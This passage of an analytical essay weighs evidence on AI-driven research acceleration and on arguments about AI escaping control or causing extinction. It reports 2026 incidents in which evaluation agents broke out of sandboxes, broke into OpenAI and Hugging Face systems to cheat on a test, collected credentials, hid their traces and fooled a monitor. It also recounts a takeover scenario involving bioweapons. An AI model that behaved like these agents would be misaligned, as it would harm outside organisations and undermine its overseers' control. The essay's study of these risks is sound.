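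Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can see the benchmark trend, which the skeptics of test scores have good reason to distrust, but has to take METR's word for the rest.

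METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it does not share the motive to exaggerate that Anthropic might seem to have had while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also understated its progress in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of that time posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning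 threshold.

Skeptics who saw no acceleration in AI progress may have read the public data correctly. Mowshowitz writes that the scores of public models jumped when Claude Mythos appeared but otherwise fit the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the models that Anthropic has kept for its own use.

### Ten times the labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both bigger training runs and better algorithms, and AI labor speeds up only the second. To double the overall pace, Anthropic would have to find better algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor,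 which Cotra puts at four to nine after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her rough estimate to ten.

She finds some confirmation in informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. These reports are weak support, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

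Cotra finds the factor of ten alarming because it could compound as models improve. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a skeptic can use the same arithmetic. If bigger training runs supplied half of the original progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labor. Quadrupling the pace requires them to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labor, even before the easy ideas run out. The supply of AI labor may well grow that much, but in this calculation a shortage of experiments greatly reduces its effect.

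### Two-to-four-hour tasks and six-day projects

Evidence from a second company suggests that AI is doing a growing share of research but not directing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that, without help, agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI described people as still central to the work.

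OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they assigned harder tasks as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents were bad at and stopped assigning them. A four-hour task is also only a small part of a research project.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. Most earlier tests had either asked agents to improve a score that a program could check or relied on overworked conference reviewers to judge AI-written papers. This study, from a project called CRUX, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differs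 from what a model for analyzing tables has learned. Since nothing about the results was online, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and separate credits for running experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal would work after a few had failed.

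The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents failed mainly in judgment. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

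Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced similar failures. Still, the study covers only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models and acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on this kind of open-ended research.

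The rejections are compatible with METR's finding. A company can double its pace while people choose the questions and AI builds the tools, runs the experiments and optimizes whatever a computer can score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid gains of this sort, such as making models cheaper to run. They don't expect explosive progress, because the work that people still do would then limit the pace of research. That expectation depends on how long the agents' judgment stays poor. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their verdicts. The CRUX study can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability, because it gave them only bad papers to judge.

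### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), published before most of this evidence appeared, argued that the history of AI was itself a reason for doubt. El Louadi wrote that sixty years after Good described this process, there had been "exactly zero instances" of it. He added that systems in self-improvement experiments had improved slightly for one or two cycles and then leveled off, that people had come up with every major new design, and that each gain in ability required more resources than the last.

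The number of years adds little to the argument, because not having seen something is evidence against it only to the extent that we would have expected to see it by now. Good's claim was about what would happen once machines could do research better than people, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine could write a useful program of any length. Self-improvement could have shown up only in the past few years, at most.

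El Louadi's charts are also weaker evidence than they appear. One shows AI's errors falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a known rule for how errors fall as computing power rises, not from measured results, so it could not have shown AI speeding up its own research. Another chart compares rising investment with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Leading models were already scoring around 90% on it, which left little room for further gains. His premise that an intelligence explosion should make each improvement take less effort is also doubtful. As Cotra's calculation illustrates, the total effort per improvement can keep rising while AI supplies a growing share of it.

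Later evidence contradicts his claim that there was no sign of acceleration. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, a month before he finished the paper, although it thinks causes other than AI contributed at first. His narrower claim, that nobody had seen sustained and autonomous self-improvement, remains true in December 2026. People still direct the research at these companies.

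### A faster pace and an explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software-driven explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. METR's finding falls well short of this. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff throughout the period, so the data doesn't show what would have happened without that growth. METR also compared only two periods and found a single doubling of the pace, whereas in an explosion the pace would keep doubling.

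*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improvement, makes the same point about experiments in which AI has improved the methods by which it improves. Gains over a few generations don't show that later generations will improve faster, because returns may diminish and checking the results may take more work each time. To find out, researchers would have to follow several generations of models and record how long each took to produce and how much computing power it used. They don't yet agree on how to measure AI's share of AI research. Companies also hold most of the data, and METR's experience suggests that much of it will stay secret.

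Anthropic's threshold doesn't settle whether AI will rapidly improve itself either, because the company can meet it by observing dramatically accelerated progress or by expecting it. Its safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if AI makes it twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

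Skeptics who are right that there will be no explosion may still be wrong to expect slow progress. Suppose people alone double AI's ability every 12 months, and AI then takes over the research and does ten times as much of it. Let *r* be 0.7, so that no explosion is possible. The first doubling takes just over a month, and each one after it takes 1.35 times as long. Progress falls below its old pace only after eight doublings, which multiply AI's ability by 256 in under three years, where people alone would have taken eight. A shortage of computing power for experiments would make the burst smaller. But Thorstad's objections apply to growth that keeps accelerating, which this kind of burst doesn't require.

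## The argument that advanced AI would not escape control or cause extinction

Very capable AI would not necessarily be dangerous, whether it arrives suddenly or after decades of steady progress. The argument that it would kill everyone has several steps, and a risk skeptic needs to reject only one.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two ways AI might cause extinction. People could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape human control and pursue aims of its own. Most of the dispute is about the second possibility. The argument for it has five premises:

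1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. It has aims that its makers did not intend.
3. It can act on those aims in the world.
4. People fail to stop it.
5. Once nobody can stop it, everyone dies, either because people are in its way or as a side effect of something else it does.

The usual support for the first premise is self-improvement, though slower progress could also make it true. The second rests on how hard it is to specify exactly what people want. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The third and fourth draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system will usually achieve its goals better, whatever they are, if it stays switched on, keeps those goals and has more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who tries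 to correct it.

LeCun denies the second premise, Narayanan denies the third, and Marcus denies the fifth. Other skeptics deny the fourth because they expect people to notice the danger and intervene.

### Whether AI would want power

LeCun thinks that people who fear AI are imagining a rival human. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence, so nobody has to build it into a machine. LeCun also wants to replace language models with systems that pursue goals set by their engineers, within guardrails that the systems can't override.

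Defenders of the extinction argument reply that it doesn't assume AI would have a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

Russell's example shows that the reason exists, but not that a trained system would act on it. That depends on how single-mindedly the system pursues its goal and what else it has learned to avoid. Most couriers don't steal vans, even when a van would help them deliver more parcels. The important evidence is how trained systems behave when breaking a rule would help them finish a task, and in 2026 several broke the rules.

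### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software, running them with fewer safeguards than its public models have. It intended most of the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and then into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

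According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they continued the attack because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

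Some of this fits LeCun's view. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Several agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical".

Other details fit the extinction argument better. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This was instrumental convergence on a small scale, and nobody had built in a desire for power. The agents' scruples affected what they did but were easy to override. One agent hesitated to attack an outside company, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

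OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. TechSpot reports that these incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. In September, the company disclosed a fourth break-in. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

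### Leaky sandboxes or reckless models

LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also blamed OpenAI's management for the July attack. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers called the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable, which gives this view some support.

But LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people asked is an awkward defense. If breaking into another company counts as doing what OpenAI asked, then what people ask for can be very different from what they want, as it was for Midas. The agents also showed some recognition that they were going too far, since one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

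In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its own models more harshly than LeCun judged OpenAI's. It concluded that they were misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a commentary on a company blog, points out that this contradicts Anthropic's July explanation. OpenAI also concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

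These explanations are compatible, because a break-in of this kind needs both a gap in the sandbox and a model that would exploit it. Fixing either would have prevented this one. But the explanations lead to different predictions.

The evidence so far suggests that bad sandboxes aren't the whole problem. If they were, better ones should end it, and the choice of model shouldn't matter much. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem in early July and resumed its work, but two days later the agents had found another way to communicate. The choice of model also seems to matter. Anthropic found that only its most recent model recognized a real target and stopped without prompting, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic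 said Claude hacked three companies*). In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a leaky sandbox can't explain those actions.

If the models are reckless, the same behavior should turn up in ordinary work, where agents have real passwords and permissions. Better containment would reduce the damage but leave the cause in place. Better training would make break-ins rarer, even when someone misconfigures a test. OpenAI has some evidence that the behavior can change. When it repeated the test with the standing instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

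That result gives some support to the view that AI can be made to obey, but even a low rate may be too high. Anthropic's six runs amount to a rate of about one in 23,500. The rate in ordinary use could be much higher or lower, but companies run agents so often that even very rare behavior will occur.

The extinction argument's first premise assumes AI that can escape any container people build, so safety would depend on what the AI is inclined to do. A model's recklessness therefore matters more to the argument than its sandbox does. But none of these incidents showed a model with a lasting aim of its own that was hostile to people. The models used methods nobody wanted, mostly while pursuing tasks people had set.

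The evidence on deception is mixed. The OpenAI agents tried to hide or erase traces of what they had done, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to catch dangerous systems. They argue in their essay that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone let it make important decisions, and they treat deception as an engineering problem. The July agents failed a test, as that view predicts, but the test caused the damage. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, adds that people are not waiting for such proof, since the American armed forces already use AI widely.

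Most of today's models behave well most of the time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how much that shows. Good behavior is evidence about what training can achieve, but it is weaker evidence about AI that people could no longer correct, because nobody has observed a system in that position.

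### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would let an AI system achieve aims that nobody intended. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better technology, not better brains. AI is also a technology, so improving it makes the people who use it more powerful too. Narayanan made this case in October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

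The cleverest people rarely run countries, which gives the argument some historical support. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts this but answers that powerful people hire clever ones, and that nobody could have developed the technology without intelligence. It also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in its users, AI can never overtake them.

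Chess shows how that comparison could fail. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted a form of chess played by teams of a person and a computer, and for years such teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person no longer improved the team's play. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to the importance of speed in chess. They argue that in many other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

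They made two predictions that test this. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction may turn out to be wrong. The reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which finds that language models have passed the median member of the public and projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Models would have to do much better than those forecasters to refute the prediction.

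The evidence on persuasion is weaker. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 usually beat people in debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, so the study didn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The reply also mentions suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Those cases show that AI can contribute to terrible harm, but not that it is more persuasive than a person.

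In the July break-in, the agents gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's systems that nobody had granted them. This is evidence that skill can turn into power quickly, at least inside computers. This is harder in the physical world. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would therefore want to preserve people. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off.

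Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, or hack whatever it needed. Their reply relies on the definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion as well as technical skill, so the third premise follows almost automatically from the first. But a skeptic can then doubt that anyone will build a system that is superhuman at persuasion and strategy as well as at mathematics and code. Both sides' arguments depend partly on definitions, since the skeptics count AI's abilities as human ones and their opponents count power as a kind of intelligence.

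Dependence on people also offers less protection than Richards and colleagues suggest. An AI system that needed power stations would need only the people who run them, and only until robots could do their jobs. Their argument is a good reason to expect a takeover to take time, but the delay would protect people only if they used it to stop the takeover.

### Whether people would notice and intervene

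In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker answered the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer with "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected people to turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

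Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They list five points at which people could act. People can decide not to build a superintelligence. They can also keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down.

Checkpoints don't fail independently, because an AI system that hid its aims well enough to get past one would probably get past the next. Adding more therefore reduces the risk less than it might seem to. If five checkpoints each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 tries. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the system could fool everyone at every stage, the overall chance of failure is at least one in ten, however many checkpoints people add.

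OpenAI staff noticed warning signs several times before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the security team cleared the message board without understanding its significance. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI did not learn about the break-in until a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reported.

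Schmidt was therefore right that people would notice something, but noticing was not enough. Once OpenAI's staff understood, they stopped the tests and locked away the main model. The company also paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic partly because no leading lab had joined a six-month pause proposed in 2023. OpenAI's response is only modest evidence against that reason, because the company acted alone, after a public embarrassment, and stopped only some of its work.

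Better monitoring might have caught the agents earlier. OpenAI says its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved that system using what it learned from the investigation, so its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. In at least one of Anthropic's cases, according to noze, a model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that was supposed to catch it.

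Governments might not have noticed the incident. AEI points out that the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail against a superintelligence, which could copy itself to many places or embed itself in power grids and banks so deeply that switching it off would do great damage. They put more hope in people deciding not to build one. That would require people to recognize a dangerous system before it was finished, and competing companies and countries would all have to hold back. Pinker's advice is sound, but following it would require the kind of cooperation that campaigners for a pause demand.

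### Human frailty

A related argument puts the danger in people rather than machines. The programmer Martin Fowler compared the July incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, he blamed the companies for not putting sufficient controls in place. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the general form as the "argument from human frailty":

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation.
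2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The first three steps are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because people might need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues also warn that the first step can become empty. If any mistake in building or using AI counts as human frailty, then every technological disaster is due to human frailty, and knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

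OpenAI's response to the July incident illustrates both points. Some of it was ordinary management, such as clearer rules about who can stop a test. But the company also began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It could not have designed that training without studying how agents get out of control, which is the kind of work that people who make this argument consider unnecessary.

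LeCun's phrase "totally preventable" has a similar weakness. Most plane crashes are preventable too, but airlines learned how to prevent them by studying earlier ones. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would get a second chance with a superintelligence. They add that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so deeply about AI that at least one side must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to trust people to overcome their failings in time.

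### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus concentrates on the last premise. He supposes for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent and trying to take over, and that nobody can unplug them. He then asks how they would kill every person, and writes that he has never seen anyone answer with "nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds it unconvincing on this point. He adds that people who predict extinction are imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work.

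Another attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligence pretends to share human values while it cures most diseases and ends poverty. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker (2026) quotes the passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and uses the heading "Really? Really?" to express his disbelief.

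Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 alive, scattered across every continent, many of them in hiding. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that it would be immensely difficult and that AI would need both the intention to do it and the ability to keep operating without human help.

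Defenders of the fifth premise often say that nobody needs to know the method. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a detailed plan, but it assumes that the contest resembles chess, where the better player almost always wins. In a war, the side that is worse at planning can have more people, better terrain or control of the electricity supply, and the other side's superior planning does not always overcome those advantages.

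A better reply is that an AI system that had already defeated all resistance would not have to kill everyone quickly. It could take decades, or it could use the land and energy that people need. Marcus's question about method is hardest to answer in scenarios where people are still fighting back, and easier if the fourth premise is true and nobody can.

Even if Marcus is entirely right, much of the danger remains. Permanent rule by machines would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it. This is easy to miss because Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction, as is common in public debate. A war in which AI killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe on either definition, but it would be by far the worst event in history. Marcus's argument is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that everyone will die by 2030, but it doesn't justify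 relaxing about AI that people can't control, and Marcus doesn't suggest that it does.

### Whether resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risk. Society would strengthen its defenses so that it could limit the damage from failures and recover, instead of relying on every AI system to be well behaved. The same defenses would work against criminals, hostile governments and misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

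People can best test this now in cybersecurity. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the July incidents were mainly failures of containment, and that the precautions defenders have relied on for three decades still determine the outcome. His company sells such precautions, but the British government's National Cyber Security Centre has reached a similar view. On November 24, 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026).

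A week later, the UK AI Security Institute published more worrying results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Working without human help, the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though it was well protected and had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

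The two reports describe different attackers. The Centre studied criminals in the fall of 2026, who mostly used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The institute tested two of the strongest public models with their safeguards switched off. If open models catch up, criminals will have similar skills, and precautions that stopped nearly every attack in November may stop far fewer. The Centre's finding is good evidence that resilience works against today's typical attacks, but it can't show how long that will last.

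The institute's result has limits too, because a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended and nobody was defending the network. A real company could use equally capable models to find its own weaknesses first and to watch for intruders. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly the company could fix those weaknesses, and many hospitals and small firms take months to install a routine update.

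Resilience also depends on surviving the early failures. Hugging Face lost some private data in July but could then repair its systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic learned enough from their incidents to change how they test models. If AI becomes more dangerous gradually, as LeCun expects, people may get many more such lessons while the damage is still small. But if a system hid its aims until it was strong enough to win, people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure. A contest between the best attacking models and defenders who had the same models would show whether defense is keeping up with attack, but defenders would still need another way to find out whether a system was hiding its aims.

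## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves the industry

Many critics spend little time on whether AI could kill everyone and object to how much people talk about it. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The present risks that critics usually mention are biased decisions, misinformation, lost privacy and lost jobs. Their case combines three claims:

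1. Attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms.
2. AI companies promote the fear because it helps them sell products, attract investors or shape regulation.
3. The fear comes from an ideology and not from evidence.

All three claims could be true of a real danger. In 2020 hospitals postponed cancer screening to cope with COVID-19, which harmed some patients, but that didn't make the virus less dangerous. Similarly, burglary is a real risk even though alarm companies profit from the fear of it.

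The claims about companies and ideology can weaken one kind of evidence, the testimony of people who say they are afraid. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, then learns that many people who build AI fear it. If those people are twice as likely to be afraid when the danger is real as when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If money or ideology would have made them afraid either way, their fear isn't evidence of danger and the estimate should stay at 5%, but their motives are no reason to lower it further.

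Whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms unfairly depends on how likely extinction is, so a critic has to show that the risk is small before calling it a distraction. El Louadi first argues that superintelligence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon, and the rest of his case depends almost entirely on that argument. He then calls the talk of existential risk "speculative ideology" and wants governments to deal with job losses, bias and concentrated computing power.

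### What happens when people read about extinction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

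People then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how far the extinction headlines shifted the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
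| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (first experiment) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do harm now. Only the 0.42-point drop in the bottom row looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not recur in the third experiment, where the reported P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop that large is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

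This is good evidence against the idea that reading about doom makes people forget about bias. But the participants read five headlines and answered straight away, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also give every problem a high rating without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

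### Laws, news coverage and money

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as it applies to institutions. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

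Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either claim. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that reducing present harms and preventing extinction sometimes conflict. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may reduce present harms without making extinction less likely.

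One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so they are not neutral. Their evidence on lawmaking is also only a handful of examples, but a fuller count supports their view. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that American states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1 that year. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. Illinois was the only state about to join California and New York in requiring the largest developers to guard against catastrophe.

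Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared from state lawmaking in 2026, and Colorado greatly weakened the one it had passed in 2024. This does look like neglect of a present harm, but fear of extinction is unlikely to be the cause. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure helped shape what the states passed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. His administration has also opposed state rules on catastrophic risk.

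News coverage didn't focus on extinction either, at least until recently. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks, 51% mentioned risks to society such as job losses and political deception, and 33% mentioned legal matters such as privacy and bias. A language model sorted the articles and put about 15% of a hand-checked sample in clearly wrong categories, so the figures are rough. They also end nearly two years before September 2026, when coverage of extinction suddenly surged.

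The evidence on money is thinner. Marcus guesses that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organizations working on AI ethics kept their funding. Neither claim shows what the donors would otherwise have done. Someone who gives money to prevent extinction might not otherwise have given it to fight biased hiring software. To show crowding out, a critic would have to find foundations, agencies or universities that moved money from one cause to the other.

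The two causes can also help each other, as the LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. Swoboda and colleagues likewise think that rules aimed at present harms may also reduce the chance of extinction.

### Whether companies sell fear

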